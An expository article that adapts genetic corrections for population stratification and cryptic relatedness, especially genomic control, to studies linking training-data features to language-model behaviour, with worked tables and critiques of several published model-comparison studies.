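# Genomic control and stratification correction for testing links between training-data features and model behaviour

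## How grouping in a sample creates false associations

Genomic control is a statistical correction that human geneticists use when they test whether a gene is associated with a disease. These tests compare people who have the disease with people who do not, and can mislead when the people come from different ancestral groups or when some of them are related without anyone knowing. Bernie Devlin and Kathryn Roeder proposed genomic control in 1999. Geneticists have since developed several other corrections for the same problem, and they now routinely apply at least one.

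People who study AI models make similar comparisons. A researcher may find that models trained on a certain kind of text give harmful answers more often than other models, and want to know whether the text is responsible. But text comes from websites, data vendors and teams of paid writers that differ in many ways at once, and the models are often built from the same earlier model. Can the corrections that geneticists developed for genes also work for features of training data?

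### Markers, alleles and the chi-square test

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, nearly all of them the same in any two people. Where the sequence differs, the alternative versions found at one place, or locus, are called alleles. A marker is a locus where a laboratory has read which alleles each person carries. Everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, so at a marker with alleles A and a, a person is AA, Aa or aa. *Population Genetics*, a set of UCSF lecture slides, gives the example of a group of 200 people with 90 AA, 40 Aa and 70 aa. That makes 220 copies of A out of 400, an allele frequency of 0.55. Alleles at neighbouring loci tend to pass from parent to child as a block, called a haplotype.

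In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who already have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), and compare how often an allele occurs in each group. Genome-wide studies repeat the comparison at about a million markers. Researchers want to find an allele that changes the risk, or at least a marker close to one. Astle and Balding (2010) explain in *Population Structure and Cryptic Relatedness in Genetic Association Studies* that a parent's two copies of a chromosome exchange material only about once per generation, so neighbouring alleles stay together for many generations. A marker can therefore indicate a nearby causal variant that the study did not measure. An association is spurious if it arises neither at a causal locus nor near one.

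The usual test starts from a two-by-two table that counts people by whether they carry the allele and whether they have the disease. For each cell, the researcher calculates E, the count expected if the allele and disease were unrelated, by multiplying the row total by the column total and dividing by the number of people. The chi-square statistic is the sum of (O − E)²/E over the four cells, where O is the observed count. Chance alone gives a statistic above 3.84 in about one sample out of twenty. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Researchers often report the size of the difference as an odds ratio, which is the odds of disease (sick people divided by healthy people) among carriers divided by the same odds among non-carriers. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

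All of this arithmetic holds only if the people are independent draws from one well-mixed population. Real samples of people often don't meet this condition, and samples of AI models very probably don't either.

### Training data and harm tests

A language model is a program that continues text, and its output depends on billions of internal numbers. To train it, the developer runs it over a huge collection of text, the training data, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch so that it predicts the next word better. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller set, often questions paired with good answers, to give it a particular skill or manner. Because fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch, a single base model can have thousands of fine-tuned descendants. Models that descend from the same base model, or share much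 of their training data, form a model family.

A training-data feature is any measurable property of the training data, such as a topic, a style, a word or a type of answer. The data's provenance is the website, supplier, annotator pool or model that produced it. A behaviour is a measured tendency of the trained model. To measure harmful behaviour, researchers give the model a fixed list of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or ordinary questions on which bad advice could hurt someone. A person or a second model then grades each answer as harmful or harmless. The share of harmful answers is the measure of the behaviour, and a cutoff turns it into a pass or a fail.

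A researcher with many models can fill in the geneticist's table, with models in place of people, the feature in place of the allele, and failing the harm test in place of the disease.

### The Gm haplotype and diabetes

The textbook case of a misleading genetic table comes from Arizona. In 1988 William Knowler and colleagues published a study of more than 4,000 members of the Pima and Tohono O'odham peoples (the latter called Papago in the literature of the time). Type 2 diabetes is very common among both peoples. They looked at Gm, a system of inherited variants of the antibody immunoglobulin G, and in particular at the haplotype Gm3;5,13,14.

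In UCSF's raw figures, 7.8% of people with the haplotype had diabetes, compared with 29.0% of those without it. The ratio is 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.18 to 0.40. (On the slides, the two columns are labelled "cases" and "controls" and 0.27 is called an odds ratio, but you only get 0.27 by treating the percentages as diabetes rates and dividing the first by the second.) From these figures, the haplotype appears to cut the risk of diabetes by almost three quarters.

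But some of the people in the study had European ancestors. Among people of full American Indian heritage, about 1% carried the haplotype and about 40% had diabetes, compared with about 66% and 15% among people of European descent. The slides also give the figures by an index of Indian heritage. Among people who scored 0, 65.8% carried the haplotype and 18.5% had diabetes. These figures were 42.1% and 28.5% at a score of 4, and 1.6% and 39.2% at a score of 8.

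So a person with the haplotype was likely to have European ancestors, and people with European ancestors had less diabetes, for whatever reason. Ancestry was a confounder, a third factor that influences both things being compared and so makes them associated. Adjusting for ancestry moved the ratio to 0.83, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.18. That interval includes 1, so the data are no longer good evidence of any effect. They do not rule out a modest one, since a 42% lower risk would still fit.

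But ancestry can't fully explain the raw gap. If the haplotype has no effect, the diabetes rate among carriers must be a weighted average of the rates in the ancestry groups, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Yet the carriers' rate is 7.8%, far below the lowest group rate of 18.5%. Something else must have differed between carriers and non-carriers, or between the sets of people behind the two sets of figures. Age is an obvious candidate, because type 2 diabetes becomes much more common with age, but the slides don't break the figures down by age.

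Astle and Balding argue that Knowler and colleagues understood the problem, did the stratified analysis, and reported no false association; they were pointing out what an unstratified analysis would have found. This seems fairer than presenting the case as a mistake, as later writers often do. *Population Stratification in the Context of Diverse Epidemiologic Surveys Sans Genome-Wide Data*, for instance, describes a failure to account for ancestry that ended in a false positive. On Astle and Balding's reading, the researchers in the best-known example of the problem knew about the groups and had a measure of them, which made the problem easier to handle.

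### Two hundred models from two suppliers

The same thing can happen with training data. Suppose a researcher has 200 models, 100 fine-tuned on data from supplier A and 100 on data from supplier B. Some of the training sets contain posts from discussion forums, and this is the feature being studied. Every model takes the same harm test.

| Supplier | Forum text in the training set | Models | Fail the harm test | Failure rate |
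|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| A | no | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| B | yes | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| B | no | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| A and B pooled | yes | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| A and B pooled | no | 100 | 16 | 16% |

A researcher who did not know about the suppliers would see only the last two rows. In total, 50 of the 200 models fail, so with no association each of those rows should have 25 failures and 75 passes. Every count differs from its expected value by 9. The chi-square statistic is 81/25 + 81/25 + 81/75 + 81/75 = 8.64, which gives a p-value of about 0.003, and the odds ratio is (34/66)/(16/84), or 2.70. The association is statistically significant by the usual standards, and the researcher might naturally recommend that developers remove forum text.

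But the failure rate is 40% within supplier A and 10% within supplier B, with or without forum text. Removing the forum text would therefore not change the failure rate, assuming nothing else in each supplier's data distorts the comparison.

The false gap equals the difference in supplier mix multiplied by the difference in failure rate. Supplier A accounts for 80% of the models with forum text and 20% of the models without it, a difference of 0.6. Models from A fail 30 percentage points more often than models from B. The product, 0.6 × 30, is 18 points, which is exactly the gap between 34% and 16%. If forum text were equally common at the two suppliers, or if the two suppliers' models failed equally often, the product would be zero and the pooled table would show no gap.

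Geneticists call this population stratification, meaning that the sample contains subgroups (strata) that differ in both the frequency of an allele and the rate of the disease. In training data, the feature corresponds to the allele and the behaviour to the disease. A harmless feature can look dangerous if it is more common in subgroups where the behaviour is also more common, as forum text is here, or protective if it is more common where the behaviour is rarer, as the Gm haplotype did. The same differences between subgroups can also hide a real effect in the pooled table.

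Grouping can create false associations with many features at once. Milet, Courtin and colleagues (2020) state in *Mixed logistic regression in genome-wide association studies* that an outcome that varies across strata will be associated with every allele whose frequency varies in the same way. Astle and Balding give the example that, in a large sample from Great Britain, many genetic variants would be associated with speaking Welsh because they happen to be more common in Wales. Similarly, if supplier A also delivers more text with British spelling, longer documents and fewer tables, then British spelling, long documents and a lack of tables will each appear to be a risk factor for harmful output.

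A bigger sample makes this worse. With 2,000 models in the same proportions, the failure rates would stay at 34% and 16%, but the chi-square statistic would rise tenfold to 86.4 and the p-value would become extremely small. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* raises the same concern about genetic studies, whose samples have grown very large in order to detect small effects. It also notes that the bias tends to shrink as the number of ethnic groups in a sample increases, because the groups' biases differ in direction and partly cancel. Two distinct groups, as in the invented example, are close to the worst case. A training corpus from hundreds of websites might be less prone to this bias, but only if the sites with more of the feature don't generally have worse data.

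Astle and Balding give several reasons why disease rates can differ with ancestry, and each has a plausible counterpart that would make models from one supplier fail more often. One population may carry more of the alleles that cause the disease, just as supplier A's data may contain some other harmful ingredient, such as a batch of bad medical advice. Populations may live in different environments, and A's customers may similarly start from a weaker base model or skip a safety step. Researchers may also have recruited cases differently from controls, for example through clinics that mostly serve one group. A collection of failing models that began with public complaints would have the same defect, because it would over-represent whichever supplier has the most users.

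The severity of stratification varies widely, even in genetics. Astle and Balding review estimates that population structure inflated chi-square statistics by only about 4% in a British diabetes study, but by about 50% in rural Iceland. The distance between groups is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Milet and colleagues took the real genotypes of 800 people from two sites in southern Benin, 20 km apart, and simulated a disease that was more common at one site than at the other. An ordinary regression then gave test statistics about 18% too large across the genome. Astle and Balding report a consensus that the effect should be modest in well-designed studies, provided that researchers match cases and controls for broad ethnic background and exclude people whose genetic background differs substantially. Researchers who collect whatever fine-tuned models are available have not taken comparable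 precautions.

### Hidden kinship

Stratification and cryptic relatedness, which is unrecorded kinship among the sampled units, can both distort the chi-square test, but they do so through different mechanisms.

In a separate example with one supplier and 100 independent models, 15 of the 50 models with forum text fail, compared with 9 of the 50 without it. The chi-square statistic is 1.97 and the p-value is 0.16, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If developers had uploaded every model twice under different names, and the researcher counted 200 models, the table would show 30 failures out of 100 against 18 out of 100. The statistic would double to 3.95 and the p-value would fall to 0.047, below the threshold. The failure rates would still be 30% and 18%, because the duplicates add no new information.

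Exact copies are an extreme case, and cousins have the same effect in a weaker form. Voight and Pritchard (2005), in *Confounding from Cryptic Relatedness in Case-Control Association Studies*, calculated how much weaker. They consider m cases, m controls and a marker allele with frequency p that has nothing to do with the disease. Let D be the number of copies of the allele among the cases minus the number among the controls. If all 4m allele copies in the sample are independent, D has variance 4mp(1 − p), and D² divided by that variance follows the chi-square distribution. If some of the cases are relatives, their alleles match more often than those of strangers, so D varies more between samples and the formula understates its variance. Leaving inbreeding aside, the true variance is about 1 + (m − 1)R times the formula's value, where R is the extra probability, compared with a random pair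 of people, that allele copies from two cases trace back to the same recent ancestor.

R is usually tiny, but m, the number of cases, multiplies it. When R is 0.0001, the factor is 1.1 with 1,000 cases and 2 with 10,000 cases.

Voight and Pritchard credit Devlin and Roeder with a reason to expect some kinship among the cases in particular. Researchers who run a genetic study of a disease believe that it is partly genetic. If so, people with the disease share some of the genes behind it, and are therefore a little more closely related to one another than to the controls. Similarly, models that fail a harm test may fail because of something they inherited from the same base model.

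Voight and Pritchard found that kinship has a negligible effect in well-designed studies of large, mixed human populations. They expected it to matter when the sampling favours relatives, or when the population has grown quickly and recently from a few founders, as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have. Astle and Balding report from the same work that kinship among the Hutterites makes a p-value of 0.001 too small by a factor of about 4. Fine-tuned language models look much more like the Hutterites than like the population of a large city, because a great many of them have descended from a handful of base models within the last few years. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, but it suggests that researchers should not assume the result for large human populations also holds for language models.

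Stratification biases the estimate, so a new sample of 200 models from suppliers A and B would show the 18-point gap again, in the same direction. Under cryptic relatedness alone, the gap in a new sample with new families could just as easily favour forum text as count against it. The estimates centre on the right value but scatter more widely than the formula allows. This difference affects which correction to use. Voight and Pritchard note that genomic control can correct for cryptic relatedness, whereas methods that sort people into ancestral groups and then test within the groups cannot.

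Astle and Balding nevertheless regard structure and relatedness as ends of one spectrum. Both reflect the full family tree of everyone in the sample, which nobody has observed. Geneticists speak of structure when large groups share remote ancestors, and of relatedness when a few people share recent ones. Astle and Balding avoid the word "stratification" because it suggests neat, separate groups, which human populations seldom form. Within Europe, for example, genetic variation follows latitude and longitude fairly smoothly. Suppliers A and B are separate in the invented example, but real suppliers may buy from one another and scrape the same websites.

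### What genetics has that training data may lack

The formula for the false gap is arithmetic, so it holds for models as well as for people. The corrections, however, depend on biological facts. A person's genes stay essentially the same for life, so diabetes cannot change a haplotype. But a developer who sees a model fail can change the training data for the next version, and then the behaviour has influenced the feature.

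Reproduction also shuffles the genome. Alleles on different chromosomes pass to children independently, so in a large population that mates at random they show no association with each other. Population structure is one likely reason for any association between them, which helps geneticists detect that structure. Features of training data are not recombined in this way. Forum text may be associated with slang, short answers and bad medical advice simply because a supplier delivered them together. Features also have no positions on a chromosome, so there is no ready equivalent of the geneticist's distinction between a nearby marker that usefully stands in for a cause and a spurious association.

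A genome-wide study tests about a million markers, most of which have little or no effect on any one disease, so geneticists can use them to see what associations grouping alone produces. A researcher with 200 models would need a comparable set of features that have no effect on the behaviour being studied. The researcher would also have to decide beforehand what the unit of sampling is, since a document, a training run or a finished model could each correspond to a person in a genetic study.

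## Choosing what to compare: documents, training runs or models

The unit of comparison can be a document, a training run or a finished model. This choice determines which features and outcomes a study can use and how many independent observations it has.

In the invented example of forum text, the researcher counted 200 models. Suppose the two suppliers had sold only four different files, one with forum text and one without from each. The spreadsheet would still have 200 rows, but the feature would have varied across only four datasets, and nobody could separate the effect of forum text from the effects of anything else peculiar to those files. Counting how often the feature varied independently is usually safer than counting rows.

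Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) met this problem with real data in *Alignment Forecasting*. Their sample covers 17 language models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure mode, they gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning. They recorded whether it chose the bad answer significantly more often afterwards, and by a wider margin than harmless fine-tuning produces. Each of the more than 5,000 rows is one combination of model, dataset and failure mode.

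These rows are not independent, because each dataset appears in many of them. In a regression on 2,336 rows, Chen and colleagues tested whether outcomes could be predicted from how often the model had chosen the bad answer before fine-tuning. The p-value for this predictor was 0.003 when they treated the rows as independent, and 0.086 when they allowed for correlation between rows with the same dataset. They also estimated that the dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 19% and the failure mode for 8%. The other 40% was specific to particular pairings of model and dataset, or was noise. For a claim about a property of the datasets, the sample size is therefore much closer to 32 than to 5,000.

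### Matching the genetic terms

The table gives the nearest equivalent of each genetic term for each choice of unit. Linkage is the tendency of neighbouring alleles to pass to a child together.

| Genetics | Unit: a document | Unit: a fine-tuning run | Unit: a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One document or training example | One base model, trained once on one dataset | One released model |
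| Marker | A word, topic or style in the document | A property of the dataset, such as its share of flattering answers | The share of some kind of text in the training data (weak: often undisclosed) |
| Disease | A label on the document (weak: a label is not a behaviour) | A change in behaviour after fine-tuning | A score on a fixed test |
| Ancestry | Website, supplier or writer | Base model, and the source of the dataset | Developer, release date and shared corpora |
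| Kinship | Duplicates, or texts by the same writer | Runs that share a dataset or a base model | Members of a model family, or saved copies from one run |
| Linkage | Words that tend to occur together (weak) | Properties that one source gives to all its data (weak) | Design choices that a developer makes together (weak) |

Fine-tuning runs match the genetic terms best. The researcher knows what went into the dataset and can measure the same model before and after.

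When researchers compare documents, the outcome is hard to measure. They can use a label that a person gave each document, or a score from training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Either way, they need further work to establish what the document does to a model.

With finished models, the marker is hard to measure. A laboratory can read a person's alleles from a blood sample, but developers often don't disclose what text they used. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. The documentation adequately reported the size of the training data for 37 releases, but its breakdown by domain for only three and by language for only two. None of the 27 releases that came with little access to the training materials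 met the domain criterion. Some developers publish partial figures. For example, Meta's report on its first Llama model listed the data sources and their proportions, but its reports on later versions had no equivalent breakdown.

Grouping finished models by provider captures some of their kinship. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) sorts 41 open models into five families this way. Models from one provider usually share a pretraining method, but this grouping misses kinship between models from different providers. EleutherAI's Pythia models and the Cerebras-GPT models, for example, were both trained on a public corpus called the Pile.

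A very large collection of models can be a very small sample. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) introduces 1,314 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. They come from 18 training runs, six random starts for each of three architectures, with 73 checkpoints per run. Every run used the same text collection, so the sample size for testing a feature of the training data is effectively one, although the design is sensible for studying how behaviour develops during training.

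### A scan of every word in a dataset

Researchers have already run scans that resemble a genome-wide study, mostly without describing them that way. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) tested every word in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for training language software. Each pair's label records whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The feature is the presence of a word, and the outcome is the label.

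Suppose a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences are in pairs with a given label. Since the three labels are about equally common, a word that carried no information would have p̂ close to p₀ = 1/3. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Gardner and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing a significance level of 0.01 by the roughly 28,000 words they tested, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 1%. A word then needs a z-score of about 5 to be significant. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold when about 57% of its occurrences share a label, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

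Very many words passed. "Nobody" almost guaranteed contradiction, but ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which leaned slightly towards neutral, also passed. As with the two suppliers, collecting more data in the same way makes such a lean more significant without making it smaller.

Gardner and colleagues call all these correlations spurious because a competent reader would never judge a pair by a single word. In genetics, the term would mean that no cause lies at or near the marker. But a model trained on SNLI may learn to answer "contradiction" when a pair contains "nobody", which would make the word a cause of the model's behaviour. An association that is spurious as a fact about language can therefore still be a good candidate for a causal link between training data and behaviour.

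Grouping by writer is unlikely to explain much of the word associations. The people hired online to write the second sentences each had habits, but they wrote one sentence of each type for every scene, so the mix of labels hardly differs between writers. The false gap from stratification is the product of two differences, and here one of them, the difference in label mix, is close to zero. Kinship is a more serious worry. A prolific writer who tends to contradict scenes with "nobody" could contribute hundreds of occurrences, and the test counts them as independent although they reflect a single habit.

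Gardner and colleagues discuss this possibility in theory, arguing that individual writers' biases should cancel as the number of writers grows, but that shared biases, such as those from the instructions, will remain. They did not repeat the scan for each writer, so a reader can't tell which associations are general and which come from a few writers.

Gardner and colleagues did check whether models learn the associations. They took an existing model fine-tuned on SNLI and gave it inputs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The gap was only 2.2 points for a different model fine-tuned on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth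 of the size. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural.

They trained no new models on altered data, but they reran the scan on a subset of SNLI that other researchers had found to produce models that generalise better. Far fewer words passed than in a random sample of the same size. This fits the idea that word associations harm generalisation, but the subset also differs from the rest of SNLI in other ways.

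### Ninety models and ten thousand websites

*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) compared finished models to learn which websites make good training data without training a model on each candidate mixture. Its sample was 90 models from a public leaderboard, and the outcome was each model's error on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

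They did not know what most of the models had learned from, so they substituted a quantity that anyone can measure: the model's loss on text from each website. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and tends to be lower for the kinds of text it trained on. They measured it on 9,841 websites at first, and on 9,952 and 13,732 in later work. For website j, the statistic is

γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l)),

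where the sum runs over all pairs of different models k and l, y is a model's error, and rankⱼ is its position when the 90 models are ordered by loss on that website. A large positive value means that models which predict the site well also do well on the benchmark. The method is to train on the sites with the highest values.

General ability is the obvious confounder, since a stronger model predicts nearly all text better and also answers more questions correctly. Thrush and colleagues report that a model's average loss over all the websites predicts its benchmark rank almost as well as their weighted selection does. On ARC Easy, a test of school science, average loss explained 86.1% of the variation among held-out models and the weighted selection explained 89.1%. The weighted selection predicted better on seven of eight benchmarks, for which they give a p-value of 0.035. This is the probability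 of at least seven heads in eight coin tosses, which assumes that the benchmarks are independent. But all eight results come from the same 90 models, and five of the benchmarks are versions of a single test in different languages.

A later result suggests the same thing. In a pool of text that other researchers had already filtered for quality, the coefficients ran from 0.23 to 0.33, and the vast majority were above 0.29. If ranks run from 0 to 1 and γ is an average over pairs, as in the paper's theory, perfect agreement gives about 0.33, so nearly every website in the pool would be associated with the benchmark about as strongly as possible. A geneticist who found nearly every marker associated with a disease would suspect a problem with the sample.

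Kinship also shows in Thrush and colleagues' plot of the models by their losses, where the Pythia, Qwen and OpenLlama families form clusters. Many of the 90 models are partly trained checkpoints from a single Pythia run. The statistic nevertheless weights every pair of models equally, and they do not report a version that adjusts for family. Judging by their names, the ten top sites for ARC Easy include two eye clinics, two children's hospitals and an animal hospital. Clear writing about health may be good preparation for school science, or losses on these sites may just happen to separate one model family from another.

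Thrush and colleagues did much stronger follow-up training than the other two scans. They trained new models with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data chosen by seven methods. Their method's average rank over eight benchmarks was 1.75, ahead of no selection at 3.75 but behind the best rival at 1.375, a handmade filter with the language chosen by hand. They then published a plan for larger experiments before running them, and trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. On a combination of 22 benchmarks, their method helped when it selected from raw web text, especially for larger models, but not when it selected from the filtered pool.

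So a scan with little protection against confounding produced a useful rule for choosing data. But the experiments tested the rule as a whole, and no run added or removed any website on its own. The eye clinics' sites may contribute something, or they may only be correlated with the sites that do.

### Web text and truthfulness

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, report an association closer to harm, in which models with more web data give less truthful answers. They compare 92 open base models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the architecture and, where the developer had disclosed it, how much of the training data came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic papers. To fill the gaps, they also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and used another language model to sort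 these texts into the same categories.

They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. To predict the scores, they used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They fitted it on two thirds of the models and predicted the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been predicted. Predictions from model size and amount of training data alone were wrong by 2.75 percentage points on average, and adding the other features reduced this error to 2.29 points. They also computed SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features behind it, and found that more web-like text was associated with lower predicted truthfulness.

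The feature in this result is the share of the models' own output that resembles web text. The documented share of web text in the training data was also available, but the selection procedure did not pick it for TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues defend the substitute by reporting a correlation of 0.92 between the two shares. But the models in that check were trained on only three public corpora, so the true web share took about three values, however many models there were.

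Model family is an obvious alternative explanation. Seventeen of the 92 models are Pythia models and eleven belong to the CodeGen series. The Pythia models share a corpus and a training recipe and date from the same period. If they score unusually on TruthfulQA for any of these reasons, anything distinctive about their writing will appear to predict truthfulness. Testing on held-out models does little to prevent this unless whole families are held out together, because models in one third help to predict models from the same family in another.

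Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is uneven, that common practice in data and architecture changed over the years, and that causal claims need experiments. They tested whether publication bias could explain their findings about architecture, but they describe no adjustment for model family.

They also trained models with 460 million parameters on mixtures that were 30%, 50% and 90% web text. As predicted, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the share of web text rose, from 28.86% to 28.40% and then 28.03%. But the total fall of 0.83 percentage points amounts to about seven of the test's 817 questions, and the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.6 points. A second measure, the model's margin between true and false answers, was best at 50% web text. The published settings list a single random seed. Liu and colleagues say that the experiments largely validated their predictions,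 but the experiments are too small to provide much evidence for or against the prediction about web text and truthfulness.

### Reshuffling, sample size and experiments

The analogy in the table is weakest for linkage, because training data has no counterpart to the reshuffling of genes. Under random mating, an association between alleles at two loci is multiplied by 1 − c each generation, where c is the probability that reshuffling separates them between parent and child. For loci on different chromosomes, c is 1/2, so about a thousandth of the association remains after ten generations. For close neighbours with c = 0.01, about 90% remains, so a lasting association is a clue that the loci are close together.

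A developer who reuses a corpus copies all its features together, so repeated reuse does not separate them. Developers also blend corpora in new proportions, which separates some features, but they do not choose the blends at random, and they often follow one another.

A child also inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random, so a comparison between siblings is free of confounding by ancestry. In a found collection of models, developers chose the training data rather than assigning it at random, and they often chose it together with everything else about the model.

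The difference in sample size is just as large. A study of 5,000 unrelated people can test a million markers and still detect a correlation of about 0.08 after a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level. With 90 independent models and 9,841 websites, a correlation would have to reach about 0.45 to be detectable. If kinship reduced the 90 models to the equivalent of 20 independent ones, the threshold would rise to about 0.80. Large effects of data on behaviour may exist, but a scan of this size would miss most moderate effects.

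However, a model developer can assign the feature, which a geneticist cannot do with people. In part of their sample, Chen and colleagues mixed bad examples into two ordinary fine-tuning corpora, at 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, and kept clean versions for comparison. If a researcher also decides at random which runs receive the feature, the experiment has the randomization that collections of existing models lack.

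The cost of the training runs depends on their scale. Thrush and colleagues trained each of their smallest models in under three hours on four graphics processors, and Liu and colleagues needed about six hours on eight for each of theirs. For hard benchmarks, on which small models do no better than guessing, Thrush and colleagues estimated that enough training runs would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Few people can afford that to test one hypothesis about forum text. Researchers will therefore often have to use existing models to study behaviours that appear only in large ones.

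## Measuring inflation with genomic control

A researcher who can't afford to retrain must work with existing models, and unrecorded suppliers and families may have enlarged every test statistic. Genomic control estimates the size of this effect from the results of the same test on many other markers, without a list of groups or a family tree. Most of these markers are unrelated to the disease. If their statistics are larger than chance would make them, the makeup of the sample is the likely reason, and it has probably enlarged the statistic at the marker of interest too.

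Nobody appears to have published a study that applies genomic control to training-data features, although someone may have done so under another name. The method therefore remains a proposal for language models.

### How shared ancestry inflates the trend test

*Genomic Control for Association Studies* (Devlin and Roeder, 1999) starts from Armitage's trend test. Each person scores 0, 1 or 2 according to how many copies of an allele they carry. With R cases and R controls, T is the total score of the cases minus that of the controls. The test statistic is T² divided by an estimate of T's variance when the marker is unrelated to the disease. In a sample of unrelated people from one population, the statistic follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For models, where a feature is either present or absent, the trend test reduces to the ordinary chi-square test.

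The trend test estimates variance from the observed spread of the scores, so it allows for a person's own two alleles resembling each other. In the UCSF group of 90 AA, 40 Aa and 70 aa, few people have mixed genotypes, and the scores have a variance of 0.79 instead of the 0.495 that independent alleles would give. A test that treated the 400 alleles as coming from 400 people would produce a statistic about 60% larger than the trend test does.

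But the trend test does not allow for alleles that resemble each other across people. Devlin and Roeder write F for the correlation between alleles from two members of the same subpopulation. At a marker with allele frequency p, each score has variance 2p(1 − p)(1 + F), and the scores of two people from the same subpopulation have covariance 4Fp(1 − p). Suppose that subpopulation k contributes aₖ cases and bₖ controls. Adding up all the variances and covariances gives

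Var(T) = 4p(1 − p) × [R(1 − F) + F Σ(aₖ − bₖ)²].

The trend test assumes a variance of 4Rp(1 − p)(1 + F). The inflation factor λ is the true variance divided by the assumed one:

λ = [1 − F + (F/R) Σ(aₖ − bₖ)²] / (1 + F).

So subpopulations inflate λ only if they contribute unequal numbers of cases and controls. When the numbers match, the sum of squared differences is zero and λ is slightly below 1. If F is 0.01, and two subpopulations contribute 60 and 40 of the 100 cases but 40 and 60 of the 100 controls, λ is 1.06. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls in the same proportions, λ is 1.77, because the squared differences grow a hundredfold while R grows tenfold.

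Kinship among the cases can do more damage. Devlin and Roeder consider cases whose alleles all have correlation F₁ with one another, and controls with correlation F₂, but no correlation between the two groups. Then

λ ≈ 1 + (F₁ + F₂)(2R − 1)/2.

In their example, F₁ is 0.001 and F₂ is zero. λ is 2 with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, and 3 with 2,000 of each. By their formula for cousins, 0.001 is roughly the correlation between fourth cousins, who are unlikely to know they are related.

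Inflation can be large even in a small sample if the models are closely related. With 50 failing models and 50 passing ones, a correlation of 0.05 among the failing models would give a λ of about 3.5. Nobody has measured this correlation for a collection of fine-tuned models, but it could plausibly exceed 0.05 among models that share a base model and have fine-tuning data copied from one another.

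### Why one factor can serve every marker

With a single marker, inflation and a real association look the same. Genomic control works because the inflation is roughly equal at all markers, so a researcher can estimate it from some markers and correct for it at others.

The allele frequency cancels out of both formulas for λ because p(1 − p) multiplies both the true variance and the assumed variance. λ therefore depends only on F and the makeup of the sample. Kinship is a property of the people sampled, so two cousins have the same chance of sharing an inherited allele at every ordinary locus.

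Devlin, Roeder and Wasserman explain in *Genomic control, a new approach to genetic-based association studies* how one factor can deal with stratification, even though stratification biases each marker by a different amount. Let dₖ be the share of cases from subpopulation k minus the share of controls from it, and let pₖ be the allele's frequency there. The false difference in allele frequency between cases and controls is then Σpₖdₖ, where only pₖ changes from marker to marker. If the subpopulations' allele frequencies have drifted apart at random, the false difference averages zero across markers and has a variance of Fp(1 − p)Σdₖ². The fixed bias at each marker therefore adds to the variance across markers, and λ includes this extra variance.

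Devlin and Roeder set three conditions for this: the markers should have similar mutation rates, no allele should be under strong selection in only some subpopulations, and F should not vary greatly between markers. From published data on 122 markers in Europeans, they estimated an average F of 0.0006 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, which they considered small enough. Their simulations suggested that variation in F makes λ too high, which reduces power but does not add false positives.

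Training data could easily violate the condition about selection. A supplier that deletes profanity or adds a disclaimer to every medical answer selects for a feature in only one subpopulation. Devlin and colleagues warn that genomic control fails if the markers under test have undergone such selection and the null markers have not. A researcher who studied medical disclaimers but calculated λ from punctuation would have this problem.

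The number of groups also matters. Theory predicts little variation in F when there are many subpopulations, and Devlin and colleagues' argument that the biases follow a bell curve requires a fair number of them. With two suppliers, the biases can have any distribution.

### Calculating λ

The researcher runs the same test on every available feature and sorts the statistics from smallest to largest. A quantile plot shows each statistic against the value expected at its rank if no feature had any association. Among 1,000 features, the 500th smallest statistic should be about 0.455 and the 950th about 3.84. If the statistics match their expected values, the points lie on the diagonal. If the sample inflates every statistic by a factor of 2, those two are about 0.91 and 7.68, and the points lie on a line twice as steep. A few strong associations appear at the top right as points well above the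 line.

Dividing by a single number makes sense only if the points follow a straight line. In Astle and Balding's plot of 2,000 null markers from a simulated population with structure, the inflation is approximately linear. A steep line can also have other causes, and *Genomic inflation factor and population structure* lists duplicate samples, a badly calibrated test and systematic technical errors among them.

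λ is the median of the observed statistics divided by 0.455. Geneticists usually prefer the median to the mean because a few very strong associations barely move it. Devlin and colleagues recommend setting λ to 1 if it comes out lower. They report simulations in which this estimate performed well with 50 or more null markers, but corrected too much on average with only 20.

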